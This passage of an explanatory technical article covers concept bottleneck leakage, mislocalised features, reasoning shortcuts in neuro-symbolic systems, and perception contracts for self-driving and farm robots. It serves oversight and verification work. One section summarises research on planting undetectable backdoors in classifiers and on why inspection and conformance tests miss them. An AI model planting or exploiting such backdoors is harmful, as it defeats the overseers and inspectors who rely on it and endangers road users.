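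In the bird data, the true attributes determine the species, so a model's concept scores can hardly predict the species better than the true values do. One of the CLIP-based models had an F1 of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.69 of the model trained on human labels, although its concepts were far less accurate. Its concept scores evidently contained a lot of species information that didn't match the concepts' names, yet LEAK was 0.01. A low LEAK score therefore doesn't establish that the features mean what their names suggest.

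The labelling models date from about 2021 to 2024, and current ones would probably produce better labels. That may not eliminate leakage, because the models trained on human labels also leaked on all three datasets.

Some designers also ask a language model to write the list of concepts. For birds, such lists have included "a loud, harsh cry", which a photograph can't show. The lists are also long. In the designs that Debole and colleagues examined, they had between 370 and more than 2,000 entries, compared with 112 in the human list. When the researchers restricted these designs to the human list, accuracy fell below the published figures. They suspect that a longer list lets more information through, as happened with the random concepts in Mahinpei and colleagues' tests.

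### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to increase λ. In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, this reduced leakage in ordinary bottleneck models but never eliminated it. On one dataset, only three of five training runs exceeded 90% accuracy when λ was 10 or more.

A more drastic option is to give the policy hard concepts (yes or no) instead of soft ones (real-valued scores). With k hard concepts, the policy can tell apart at most 2^k kinds of input, which limits leakage only if k is small. Fourteen hard concepts allow 16,384 combinations, enough to give each of the 11,788 photographs in the bird dataset its own.

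The cost depends on the task:

| Task | Soft concepts | Hard concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes, all six concepts | 100% | 100% |
| 3D shapes, two concepts missing | 67.5% | 65.3% |
| 3D shapes, policy too simple for the task | 99.8% | 85.4% |
| Survival in intensive care | 83.1% | 81.7% |
| Birds, 45 of 112 concepts | 55.6% | 46.5% |

The first three rows come from Parisini and colleagues and the last two from Ragkousis and Parbhoo, who used decision trees as the policy.

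In the third row, the policy was linear, but the label depended on the concepts in a nonlinear way. Given the true concepts, a linear policy could reach only about 86%. With soft concepts the system reached 99.8%, so the perception module must have computed what the policy could not. A simpler policy is easier to read, but joint training may then move part of the decision into the opaque module. A more complex policy with hard concepts may be easier to oversee than a simple one with soft concepts.

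Researchers disagree about whether hard concepts leak at all. Parisini and colleagues treat their leakage as zero by construction and measured values close to zero. Makonnen and colleagues write that hard concepts still leak, though less, and cite Mahinpei and colleagues' digit experiments, where even random yes/no features leaked. Training partly explains the difference. Parisini and colleagues trained the module on the concepts alone and the policy on the true values, so neither part could adapt to the other. If engineers also train the module on the final outcome, a hard feature can leak through its errors. For example, a module meant to output "yes" when the gap is 30 m or less could learn to output "yes" at 42 m on a wet road.

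As a compromise, Ragkousis and Parbhoo propose keeping the tree built on hard concepts and allowing soft splits only in the leaves that need them. On bird data, this raised accuracy from 46.5% to 47.4%, far below the 55.6% of a tree that could use soft scores everywhere, but it kept the paths to all other leaves free of soft splits.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, make two changes to a model with hard concepts. First, the module predicts the concepts autoregressively, using the earlier ones to predict each new one. This recovers relationships that separate yes/no answers lose, such as that a bird with a black back often has black wings. Second, they add a side channel for information that the concept list lacks. The side channel can recover accuracy, but Parisini and colleagues warn that a model may rely on such a channel so heavily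 that it becomes a black box again. Ragkousis and Parbhoo add that the channel's contents are hard to interpret and may overlap with the named concepts.

Information-bottleneck training, which Almudévar and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps real-valued scores but penalises the information each one carries about the image beyond its own concept, I(Ĉᵢ; X | Cᵢ). The penalty pulls the scores of all images with the same concept value towards the same distribution. If it worked perfectly, each score would depend only on the true value of its concept and random noise, so no policy using the scores could do better than one given the true values, and accuracy in the vote could not exceed 75%.

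Adding the missing concept avoids this trade-off. Ragkousis and Parbhoo found that leakage fell as they gave their bird classifier more groups of attributes. For the braking car, the designer could add a "wet road" feature and write a second threshold into the rule. But somebody has to know what is missing and label it in the training data.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who led the 2022 work on concept embedding models, argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and that few people will use a model that gives up much accuracy for purity. The sensible aim is then to control leakage rather than eliminate it. Leakage counts as benign if it meets two conditions:

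- **Sufficiency:** the extra information covers everything relevant to the label that the named concepts omit.
- **Localisation:** the information that belongs to a concept sits in the part of the representation that an intervention replaces.

To encourage both sufficiency and localisation, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. At each training step, the true concept values replace the estimates, and the term penalises errors in the resulting output. The term is Σ T(π(z, u), y), summed over the training examples, where u is the unnamed information. Under certain assumptions, including that localisation already holds, minimising this term is equivalent to maximising sufficiency. Localisation itself is not guaranteed, but Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it emerges because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the concept where the intervention puts it is simpler than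 encoding it again elsewhere.

The main experiment kept only 22 of the 112 bird attributes. A bottleneck model with minimal leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A model trained with the extra term, which had 500 unnamed scores alongside the 22 named ones, identified 73.3%. Its named concepts were almost exactly as accurate as the first model's. Correcting them improved its accuracy, and it remained more accurate than the first model throughout the corrections. Without the extra term, the same design hardly responded to corrections.

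Both policies were linear, so Espinosa Zarlenga also compared their weights. On average, 4.3 of a species' five largest weights belonged to the same concepts in both models. Two clean models trained from different random starts shared 4.5, and a leaky model trained without the extra term shared only 2.0 with the clean model.

These results refute the claim that leakage always makes interventions fail, but the method has limits. On an animal dataset with only 9 of 85 concepts, models that stored leaked information directly in the named scores became less accurate as people corrected those scores, because each correction overwrote that information. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage can make interventions unreliable on unfamiliar data, and does not dispute concerns about models that learn misleading shortcuts.

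### An overseer who only reads

Successful interventions are reassuring for a radiologist who corrects findings one patient at a time. They are less reassuring for someone who reads a driving policy in advance and then lets the car drive, because that person needs to predict the car's actions from the named features. Parisini and colleagues note that bad results under intervention prove leakage, but good results do not rule it out. Their concept embedding models could leak heavily and still respond well to intervention.

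Even with ideal benign leakage, an overseer who can read only the named scores sometimes has to guess the system's answer. Suppose a new system for the vote reports p and q cleanly and puts the sign of r in a third, unnamed score. The policy answers yes if at least two of the three are positive. Both of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions hold, and the system is always right, with or without corrections. But p and q have opposite signs half the time, and in those cases the overseer can predict the answer no better than chance.

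Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that users cannot fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, but replies that no concept model can fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. This reply conflates two kinds of explanation. A model without leakage but with an incomplete list cannot explain why the correct answer is correct, but its policy does explain why it gave its answer, because anyone can recompute that answer from the named features, even when it is wrong.

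In the bird results, one model was right on 73.3% of images and the other on 47.6%, so they must have given different answers on at least 25.7%. An overseer who used the clean model's policy to predict the leaky model's answers would be wrong at least that often, despite the similar weights. The overseer would also learn little about the combined effect of 500 unnamed scores by comparing the five largest weights. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, five weights of 2 can change a total by at most 10, while 500 weights of 0.1 can change it by up to 50.

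Overseers can measure the problem directly by counting how often the system's output differs from what the policy's text implies for the true values of the named features. In the original two-score code for the vote, they differ in a quarter of cases, although the system's accuracy is perfect and the measured harm from interventions is zero. This count would also meet Espinosa Zarlenga's demand that critics of leakage state a criterion that evidence could contradict.

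Keeping the unnamed information in a separate score, rather than hiding it in the named ones, still lets the designer limit its influence. Suppose the braking rule becomes "brake fully once the estimated gap minus u is 30 m or less", where u is an unnamed score between 0 and 15 m. The module could raise u from 0 to 15 m on wet roads, making the car brake at 45 m instead of 30 m. An overseer who cannot interpret u can still tell from the rule that the car will start braking at a reported gap between 30 m and 45 m, with the exact distance depending on the opaque module's value for u.

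## Features that predict well but mean something else

Suppose the braking car's perception module was trained only on parked cars, all 1.8 m wide. It could learn to estimate the gap from how wide the obstacle looks in the image, since an object looks half as wide at twice the distance. The estimate is exact for parked cars. But a pedestrian 0.6 m wide looks as narrow as a car three times as far away, so the module reports three times the true gap. The car starts braking at a reported gap of 30 m, when the pedestrian is 10 m away, and hits them at 15.5 m/s (56 km/h).

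A leakage score calculated on parked cars would be zero, because the number labelled "gap" matches the true gap exactly and contains no other information. Further testing on parked cars will not reveal that the number responds to something other than the gap.

### Where a concept looks

A saliency map can help check what a feature responds to by marking the pixels that most affected a network's output. When Margeloiu and colleagues drew these maps for the bird classifier, the map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and none of the three mapping methods they tried highlighted the leg for "leg colour". Both results held under both joint and independent training. Independent training does not reward the module for encoding the species in its scores, so that incentive cannot explain the results. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to studying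 concept bottleneck models.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*. Their module predicted the bird attributes with 96.85% accuracy, but the most relevant pixel was on average about 100 pixels from the named body part, in images 299 pixels wide. Two random points in a square of that size are about 156 pixels apart on average, so the relevance maps did better than chance, but not well enough to place a concept on a wing or a leg. The distance also depends on the method used to produce the maps, since one that Margeloiu and colleagues had used gave distances about a third larger for the same model.

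The labels probably explain how the module can be so accurate while using the wrong part of the image. The version of the bird data that most researchers use gives every photograph of a species the same attributes. Male and female mallards share one list although they look different, and the data list a tail colour even for photographs that cut off the tail. A module that recognises the species from the head can therefore predict the tail colour without using any information from the tail.

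### Changing the wrong part of the image

A more direct test is to alter part of the image and see whether the concept's score changes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that determines whether the concept is present. Changes outside that region should not affect the score.

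The researchers first blacked out the named part of each image, then parts that belong to other concepts. On the birds, blacking out the named part moved the score by 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blacking out an irrelevant part moved it by 0.107. In one photograph, the predicted tail colour stayed the same after the tail was blacked out. On everyday photographs, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons, the figures were 0.144 and 0.095, so the module relied somewhat more on the named part.

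Newer designs still had the problem on birds. Concept embedding models scored 0.035 for relevant parts and 0.034 for irrelevant ones. A design that takes its concept labels from a vision-language model scored 0.053 and 0.052. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports the same weakness in earlier designs of that kind, whose heat maps mostly highlighted irrelevant regions or several body parts at once.

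Raman and colleagues also searched for the change outside the local region that would move a concept's score the most. They used artificial images of triangles and squares in which shapes at different locations were uncorrelated, so the module could not use one to predict another. Seven-layer networks identified every shape correctly, yet a change outside the region could move a concept's score by more than 0.9. Even in the least affected networks, the largest shift was at least 0.4. Deeper networks were more affected even when the number of parameters stayed the same, and neither of two changes to the training objective brought the largest shift below 0.6 without lowering accuracy.

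The worst-case result matters less for ordinary use than the result on birds, although it sounds more alarming. When the researchers blacked out parts of the artificial images, the seven-layer network's scores moved by 0.500 for the relevant shape and only 0.052 for irrelevant ones, as they should. A carefully made image could fool that network, but the bird classifier relied on the wrong body parts even in ordinary photographs.

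A third test compared real images that share a concept's true value but differ in other ways, and recorded the largest difference in that concept's score. This difference shrank as the training images covered more combinations of concepts, which suggests that better data could help.

### Labels that tell concepts apart

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, tested that idea with playing cards. Each image showed three cards, the concepts were the individual cards, and the task was to name the poker hand. In two versions of the data, the cards appeared in many combinations, but in a third, each type of hand always consisted of the same three cards, much as each bird species has a fixed list of attributes.

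Concept accuracy was above 99.9% in all three versions, but their saliency maps differed. With varied combinations, 70% to 80% of the positive relevance for most concepts fell on the right card. For an ordinary network without concept labels, the figure was 30% to 40%, about what an even spread over the three cards would give. With fixed hands, most concepts also drew on the wrong cards. The two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, so the module could not learn which card matched which concept. The four of spades appeared in two different hands, and the module located it correctly.

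Results on about 224,000 chest x-rays were mixed. The concepts were findings such as fractures and fluid in the lungs, and the researchers compared the saliency maps with regions that radiologists had outlined. The maps differed clearly between findings when labels were specific to each image, but were nearly identical when labels were shared by a whole class. Even for the best-located finding, less than 40% of the relevance fell inside the outlined region. Software had extracted the training labels from written reports, and the researchers counted uncertain findings as present, so many labels were probably wrong.

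These results depend on saliency maps, which have the weakness that Margeloiu and colleagues pointed out. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) avoids it with a model that scores each patch of the image separately, so a reader can see directly where a concept's score peaks. With labels shared by the whole species, the model predicted body, wing and tail concepts mainly from the head. With labels for each photograph, the peaks were spread more evenly over the right parts.

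Engineers can also train the module to attend to the right part of the image. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) describes training a bird model on the positions of the body parts as well as on the attributes. The share of parts that the model located correctly rose from 8.0% to 70.4%. Such a model's correct predictions can still be counted as errors. In one photograph of a blue bird, the model attended to the bird's body and predicted blue for its forehead, back, throat and other parts. The standard test counts all of those predictions as errors because the dataset lists a different colour for that species.

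### The right action from the wrong features

Labelling features is expensive, so engineers sometimes write a rule they know is correct and train the perception module only on the final actions. They hope the module will have to learn what the features in the rule mean in order to get the actions right. Researchers call these systems neuro-symbolic, because they combine a neural network with symbolic rules.

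Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed that this hope often fails. They studied reasoning shortcuts, in which a model assigns the wrong meanings to features but still produces the right outputs under the known rules. Their main example is a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light.

The rule uses two yes/no features, "pedestrian" and "red light", so there are four possible situations. A module that treats every image of the same situation alike amounts to a map α, which turns the true features z into an estimate ẑ = α(z). Training on actions accepts any map for which π(α(z)) = π(z) in every situation:

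| True situation | Correct action | Estimates that give this action | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither | 1 |
| Red light only | Stop | Red light only, pedestrian only, or both | 3 |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light only, pedestrian only, or both | 3 |
| Both | Stop | Red light only, pedestrian only, or both | 3 |

Of the 4⁴ = 256 maps, 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 give the right action on every image, so more data cannot separate them. Only one of the 27 has the intended meaning.

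One of the shortcuts swaps the two features, so it reports a pedestrian as a red light and vice versa. The car still stops whenever it should. There is no hidden misalignment by the definition used so far, because the car's actions always match what the policy's text appears to mean. The only sign of the swap is a false explanation, such as a recorded red light when the car stopped for a pedestrian.

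Suppose someone edits the policy to "stop only for pedestrians", perhaps for an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. When a pedestrian steps out and there is no red light, the module reports "red light only" and the car drives on. At a red light with nobody in the road, the car stops unnecessarily. Other maps fail too. Of the 27 maps, 15 make the car drive on in at least one of the two situations with a pedestrian, and only four give the right action in every situation under the new rule.

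An overseer who can read a policy will want to correct it or reuse it elsewhere, and a shortcut becomes dangerous when they do. Shortcuts also limit formal verification. A proof that the car always stops when the "pedestrian" feature is on may be valid without showing that the car stops for pedestrians, because the feature may track something else.

### When shortcuts arise

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) traces shortcuts to four causes: the rule, the training data, the training objective and the range of maps the network can learn.

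A shortcut is possible only when the rule assigns the same action to several combinations of feature values. If M combinations share an action and every combination occurs in training, that action multiplies the number of acceptable maps by M^M. In the pedestrian example, three combinations lead to stopping and one to going, which gives 3³ × 1¹ = 27 maps. A rule with a different action for each of the four combinations would leave only the intended map. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, a 2026 paper, attributes shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. The pedestrian rule is symmetric because swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" leaves it unchanged.

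Gaps in the training data make this problem worse. If no training image shows a pedestrian and a red light together, the module may report anything in that situation, and 36 maps fit the data. Under nine of them, the module reports neither a pedestrian nor a red light, so the car drives through the red light towards the pedestrian.

Sometimes a little more data is enough to rule out the wrong readings. Marconato and colleagues describe a network that learns to read digits only from the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 forces it to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then forces it to read 3 correctly, and therefore 2.

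The count shows that shortcuts are possible but doesn't measure how often models learn them. The 2023 experiments suggest that they often do. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system to add two handwritten digits, using every combination of digits, and kept 30 nearly perfect models of each kind. Between 83% and 100% of each kind had learned a shortcut. No models learned one when the network had to process each digit separately.

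Separate processing did not help once the training data had gaps. When trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, one system had an F1 score of 99.3% on the sums but 0.2% on the digits themselves. The driving results below are also F1 scores.

### What the remedies achieve

The pedestrian example is small enough to count how many maps survive each remedy:

| Added to training on actions | Maps that still fit |
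|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| The image must be recoverable from the features, so no two situations may share an estimate | 6 |
| Feature labels for images with only a pedestrian | 9 |
| Feature labels for images with only a pedestrian or only a red light | 3 |
| A second task, "stop only for pedestrians" | 4 |
| Two further tasks, "stop only for pedestrians" and "stop only for red lights" | 1 |
| Each feature may depend only on its own true value | 1 |

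The method in the second row does not prevent the swap, because the swap still gives each situation its own estimate. Feature labels do prevent it, but if only two of the three situations are labeled, the module's output for the third can still be wrong. The method in the last row requires a way to limit the input of the "pedestrian" part of the network to pedestrians. In a street scene, that takes another detector, which makes its own mistakes.

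Training on several tasks worked very well in arithmetic. Systems that learned only to add a few pairs of digits scored about 0% at recognizing the digits, while those that learned to add and multiply scored between 98.3% and 99.8%. But the second task has to be well chosen, and the training images need correct answers for it too.

Marconato and colleagues got less encouraging results for driving, where they used dashcam images with 21 yes/no features and four actions: move forward, stop, turn left and turn right.

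| Training | Score on actions | Score on features |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions, with a penalty for using few feature values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Actions and feature labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Actions and feature labels, with the penalty | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Feature labels raised the feature score by 21 points and lowered the action score by three. A team that chose its model by action score would therefore pick one whose features match the labels less well. The labels were part of the problem, since for many images they marked as absent the features needed to predict a left turn. In the later overview, Marconato and colleagues list four remedies that researchers have tried on this driving data, including feature labels, and none prevented all shortcuts.

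Researchers have recently tried to reduce the amount of labelling needed. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses a single labelled example of each concept to choose between the maps that fit equally well. According to the overview, a few labelled examples per concept can rule out as many shortcuts as full labelling, provided that images of different concepts form separate clusters inside the network. That condition is plausible for digits but doubtful for pedestrians, who vary far more. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) instead change the architecture so that each output of the network is tied to exactly one statement in the rules. This reduced shortcuts considerably, though again on handwritten digits.

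An overseer can also look for shortcuts before training. The benchmark collection rsbench includes a program that estimates how many shortcuts a task allows, given the rule and the combinations of features in the data. To use it on the braking or lane-keeping car, someone would first have to divide each continuous feature into a limited number of ranges.

### Making the module admit doubt

If no remedy removes all the shortcuts, the perception module can at least flag features that may have the wrong meaning. A method called bears trains several perception modules, typically five to ten, to solve the task while assigning different meanings to the features. The modules still agree on a feature if the rule and the data determine its meaning. Otherwise they disagree, and averaging their predictions gives an uncertain result.

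An overseer could average all 27 maps in the pedestrian example. On an empty road, every map reports that neither feature is present. With a pedestrian in the road, two thirds of the maps report a pedestrian and two thirds report a red light, but all of them lead the car to stop. The overseer would see that the action is certain but the two features are not, which is a good reason to leave the rule alone until someone has labelled some images.

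The module has to report its uncertainty about the two features jointly. If it gave only two separate probabilities of ⅔ and the policy treated them as independent, the policy would compute a one in nine chance (⅓ × ⅓) that neither feature was present, and the car would no longer be certain to stop. Many neuro-symbolic systems assume independence because it speeds up the calculation, but the overview cites a proof that this assumption prevents most of them from representing their own shortcuts. In practice, these systems tend to assign high confidence to features they have learned with the wrong meaning.

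Disagreement between modules is evidence of a shortcut, but agreement does not rule one out, because all the modules may have learned the same wrong meaning. This would happen if they had all trained on parked cars of the same width.

### Features corrupted on purpose

A company that buys its perception module has to consider deliberate faults as well as accidental ones. The supplier, or someone who tampered with the training, may have planted a backdoor, which is a hidden fault that changes the model's output when the input contains a signal known only to the attacker. The braking car's module might report accurate gaps for years, then report 100 m when the signal appears.

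*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about whether an inspector with realistic computing power could find such a fault. Both rest on cryptographic assumptions.

If secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that inspectors who can only run the model on inputs of their choice have no feasible way to find one on which it differs from the clean version. The backdoored model is just as accurate in their tests. The backdoor is much harder to detect than the flaw in the module that misjudged one obstacle in a hundred, which 500 random tests would miss less than 1% of the time.

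The other result is that even inspectors who can also read every weight and all the training data cannot tell a clean model from a backdoored one. The proof applies only to certain simple networks that rely on randomly chosen weights, and it needs stronger assumptions about how hard particular mathematical problems are to solve. Nobody has proved the same for the large networks that process camera images in cars. The theorems are not evidence that any existing module contains a backdoor, and cruder backdoors may well be detectable.

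The same construction can produce a classifier that looks robust to small changes in its input, even though the attacker can change its output on any input by altering that input slightly. Statistical conformance tests do not rule this out, because they are valid only if future inputs resemble the tested ones, and the attacker decides when altered inputs appear.

A readable policy still limits what the attacker can do. Through the braking rule, a corrupted gap estimate can only make the car brake needlessly or fail to brake. The overseer can work out this worst case from the policy without finding the backdoor, then decide whether the gap needs a second measurement from a different supplier's sensor.

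## Contracts that bound what perception may report

An overseer can use the braking rule to work out which gap estimates would cause a collision and which are safe to act on. A perception contract lists the safe estimates for every situation, so engineers can test the perception module against the list without knowing how the module works. The name comes from software engineering. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a contract in that field is a commitment that a program's output will fall within a specified range for a given input.

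### Specifying the car instead of the pixels

LaneNet, the network in the lane-keeping car, has no specification to check it against, because a pixel-level definition of a lane would have to cover worn paint, wet asphalt, low sun and the shadows of trees. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) describe the same obstacle in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*: nobody can formally characterise the set of images a camera might record from a given position. Proving that the network reads the position correctly would require that characterisation.

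Researchers often prove robustness instead, meaning that a small change to an image barely changes the network's output. But a robust network can still misread the lane in the same way every time. Image size is another obstacle to proofs. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), Hsieh, Li and colleagues reviewed proofs about whole camera-based control systems, and the largest images they knew of were black and white and 16 pixels square. Those images have 256 pixels, while LaneNet's have 131,072.

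The requirement on the car, by contrast, is a single inequality. In a lane 4 m wide, the middle of the car's front axle must stay within 2 m of the lane's centre line, so |d| ≤ 2. An estimate is acceptable in a given state if it leads to a steering angle that keeps the car in the lane, which can be worked out from the steering formula and the car's dynamics. Engineers then only have to compare two numbers reported by the module with the car's true position.

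### Two conditions and a short proof

A contract M assigns to each true state s a set M(s) of feature estimates. Let I be an invariant that contains only safe states, and let E be a range of outside conditions such as lighting and road surface. In the common notation, the definition that Miao and colleagues give has two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state s in I, and under all conditions in E, the module's estimate g(x) lies in M(s).
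- **Correctness:** for every state s in I and every estimate ẑ in M(s), the next state F(s, π(ẑ)) is also in I.

Conformance and correctness together guarantee that a car that starts in I never leaves it. If the car is in a state s in I, conformance ensures that the module's estimate lies in M(s), and correctness ensures that acting on any estimate in M(s) keeps the car in I at the next step. The same argument applies to every later step.

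Each condition is easy to meet without the other. If M(s) contains every possible number, every module conforms, but correctness holds only for a policy that is safe whatever the module reports. If M(s) is empty, correctness holds trivially, but no module conforms. A useful contract has to permit everything the real module reports and exclude any report that would make the policy act unsafely.

The definition also helps an overseer because only conformance depends on the opaque module. Correctness depends on the policy and the dynamics, which people can read and analyse. Engineers need the true state to test conformance, so they must use a simulator or a vehicle with more accurate sensors. A car on an ordinary road has only the estimate, so Miao and colleagues instead use the contract's preimage, the set of true states that could have produced a given estimate.

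### A contract for the braking rule

A suitable invariant for the braking car has two parts. Before the car starts braking, the gap must be at least 25 m, the car's stopping distance from 20 m/s. Once it is braking, the gap must be at least the stopping distance at its current speed. Full braking preserves this second part, so the car can violate the invariant only by braking too late.

A car that doesn't brake covers 2 m before the next frame, which gives the following contract:

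| Situation when the frame arrives | Result of not braking | Estimates the contract allows |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet braking, true gap 27 m or more | Gap still at least 25 m at the next frame | Any |
| Not yet braking, true gap from 25 m to just under 27 m | Gap below 25 m, too late to stop | 30 m or less |
| Already braking | Cannot happen, since the rule keeps the brakes on | Any |

If the car hasn't braked earlier, exactly one frame of each approach falls between 25 and 27 m. The contract requires only that the estimate in that frame be 30 m or less. This is the loosest contract that protects the invariant, so the errors that matter are exactly those that put the estimate above 30 m in that frame.

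The module that overestimates every gap above 40 m by 20 m conforms to the contract, but the one that overestimates by 5 m at 30, 28 and 26 m does not, because it reports 31 m at a true gap of 26 m. A constant overestimate of up to 3 m always conforms. With a constant overestimate of 4 m, a frame taken at a true gap of 26 m passes but one at 26.5 m fails, which is why frame timing mattered in the earlier collision examples.

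A designer could instead require every estimate to be within 3 m of the true gap. This simpler contract is also correct, but it would reject the module whose 20 m errors are harmless.

Even the loosest contract covers only what the invariant covers. Since the invariant is about collisions, an overseer who also wants to rule out needless braking has to add that requirement.

A contract also requires safe estimates, which are not always accurate. On the wet road where the car needs 40 m to stop, by the same calculation, the module must report 30 m or less when the true gap is between 40 and 42 m. The leaky module that reports 12 m too little on wet roads satisfies this contract, while an accurate module violates it. When the true value lies outside M(s), the policy is at fault, and the overseer should rewrite the rule rather than look for a module that compensates. Miao and colleagues exclude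 such cases by assuming that the controller is safe with perfect perception.

### Fitting a contract to a real module

The braking rule has one feature and one threshold, so its contract fits in a small table. For the lane-keeping car, Hsieh and colleagues calculated a contract by computer. They simulated a small electric vehicle that drives at 2.8 m/s (10 km/h) and adjusts its steering ten times a second. Their method has five steps:

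1. **Split the state space.** They considered offsets of up to 1.2 m and headings of up to 15° to either side, and divided these states into a grid of 40, 80 or 160 cells.
2. **Fit the typical bias.** For each cell, they ran LaneNet on at least 300 simulated images of roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. Linear regression then gave the module's typical estimate, Az + b, as a function of the true features z. If LaneNet tends to place the car too far to the left in that cell, A and b capture the tendency.
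3. **Find the nearest dangerous estimate.** An optimisation program searched all states in the cell for the estimate closest to Az + b that would take the car out of the invariant. The contract allows every estimate within a ball around Az + b whose radius is just below that distance. If no estimate is dangerous, it allows them all.
4. **Check the code.** They replaced LaneNet with a stand-in that may return any estimate in M(s), and used CBMC, a program verifier for the language C, to check the steering code and a model of the car's motion. This matters because code can differ from the formula on paper. For example, the C version calculates the arctangent with a function that avoids dividing by zero.
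5. **Measure agreement.** They ran LaneNet on further images and counted the share of its estimates that fell inside the ball.

The data determine where each ball lies, and the safety requirement determines its size. The contract is therefore correct by construction, and the measurements show how often LaneNet's outputs satisfy it. In the 2022 version of Hsieh and colleagues' work, each cell took about 7 to 10 seconds to compute, so even the finest grid took less than 25 minutes.

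In the finest grid, agreement exceeded 90% in several cells but was very low in others. Some of the lowest values came from cells where the car was centered in its lane and pointing straight ahead.

### Why agreement was lowest in the safest place

The cause was the invariant that Hsieh and colleagues chose. It required that the car's tracking error, a measure of how far the car is from the ideal position and heading, never grow from one step to the next, rather than only that the car stay in its lane. A car with no tracking error can meet that requirement only if the next estimate is almost perfect.

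The effect is easy to calculate for the simplified lane-keeper from the discussion of smooth loops, which follows d' = d − 0.1 · d̂. The offset d doesn't grow if |d − 0.1 · d̂| ≤ |d|. For a car to the left of centre, where d is positive, d̂ must therefore lie between 0 and 20d, so any error up to d is safe. If the car only has to stay within 2 m of the centre, the condition is |d − 0.1 · d̂| ≤ 2, and the error can be as large as 20 − 9d.

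| True offset | Tolerated error if the offset must never grow | Tolerated error if the car must stay within 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 m | 20 m |
| 0.1 m | 0.1 m | 19.1 m |
| 1 m | 1 m | 11 m |
| 2 m | 2 m | 2 m |

How much perception error a contract allows at each position depends on the choice of invariant. The lane requirement allows the most error in the middle of the lane, where the stricter requirement allows none. Violating the strict contract can be harmless, as with the earlier car that settled 20 cm off centre because of a constant perception error. It breaks that contract as soon as it leaves the centre line.

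Hsieh and colleagues confirmed this explanation by changing the measure of tracking error. One version used the size of ψ + arctan(K · d / v), the expression from the steering formula, which is zero whenever the car's heading compensates for its offset. Agreement was low along the whole diagonal band of states where this happens. When they measured offset alone, the band moved to the centre line. When they combined offset and heading into a single distance, it shrank to a spot at the origin. LaneNet was the same in all three cases, so the requirement caused the low agreement in those regions.

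Astorga and colleagues loosened the requirement to let the tracking error grow as long as it stays below a threshold ρ. With ρ set to 1, the trouble in the middle of the lane disappeared, but real failures remained. When the car was near the edge of the lane and pointing away from its centre, LaneNet often failed, and the controller steered the car off the road.

Smaller cells also raised agreement, partly because the regression fits a small region better and partly because one bad state in a large cell shrinks the ball for the whole cell. Agreement rose again when Hsieh and colleagues tested only on two-lane roads, where LaneNet's estimates varied less.

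### Crop rows and a warning about percentages

The same method gave similar results for a farm robot that drives between rows of corn. Its perception module, a ResNet-18 network, estimates the robot's heading and its offset from the middle of the row. The robot hits the corn if it drifts more than 22.8 cm to the side. If it turns by more than 30°, the network becomes so inaccurate that the robot may not recover.

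Hsieh and colleagues tested simulated fields with corn at three stages of growth and tobacco at two. As with LaneNet, agreement improved with finer grids and was low near the ideal position. It was also low in two corners of the grid, where the robot was close to violating the invariant. The two systems use different networks and different models of motion, so the pattern isn't specific to LaneNet.

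Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading 90% agreement as a 90% chance of safety. They sampled positions and conditions evenly within each cell, whereas a real car spends far more time in some positions than in others and meets weather that the simulator doesn't include. Nobody knows how the two distributions are related.

The percentage is also measured per estimate rather than per journey, so a module that makes ten estimates a second and conforms 90% of the time violates its contract about once a second. A violation doesn't necessarily lead to an accident, because the ball leaves out many safe estimates and the invariant is stricter than staying in the lane. A low percentage shows that the proof doesn't cover a region, and an overseer has to look at the images to find out whether the car is in danger there.

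### Contracts as decision trees

Astorga and colleagues describe the set of safe estimates with a decision tree, which can represent more complicated sets than a ball can. A learning program starts with pairs of true and estimated features from camera images and builds a tree that accepts them all. A solver then searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the learning program adds the pair as a counterexample and builds a new tree. The process stops when the solver finds no such pair.

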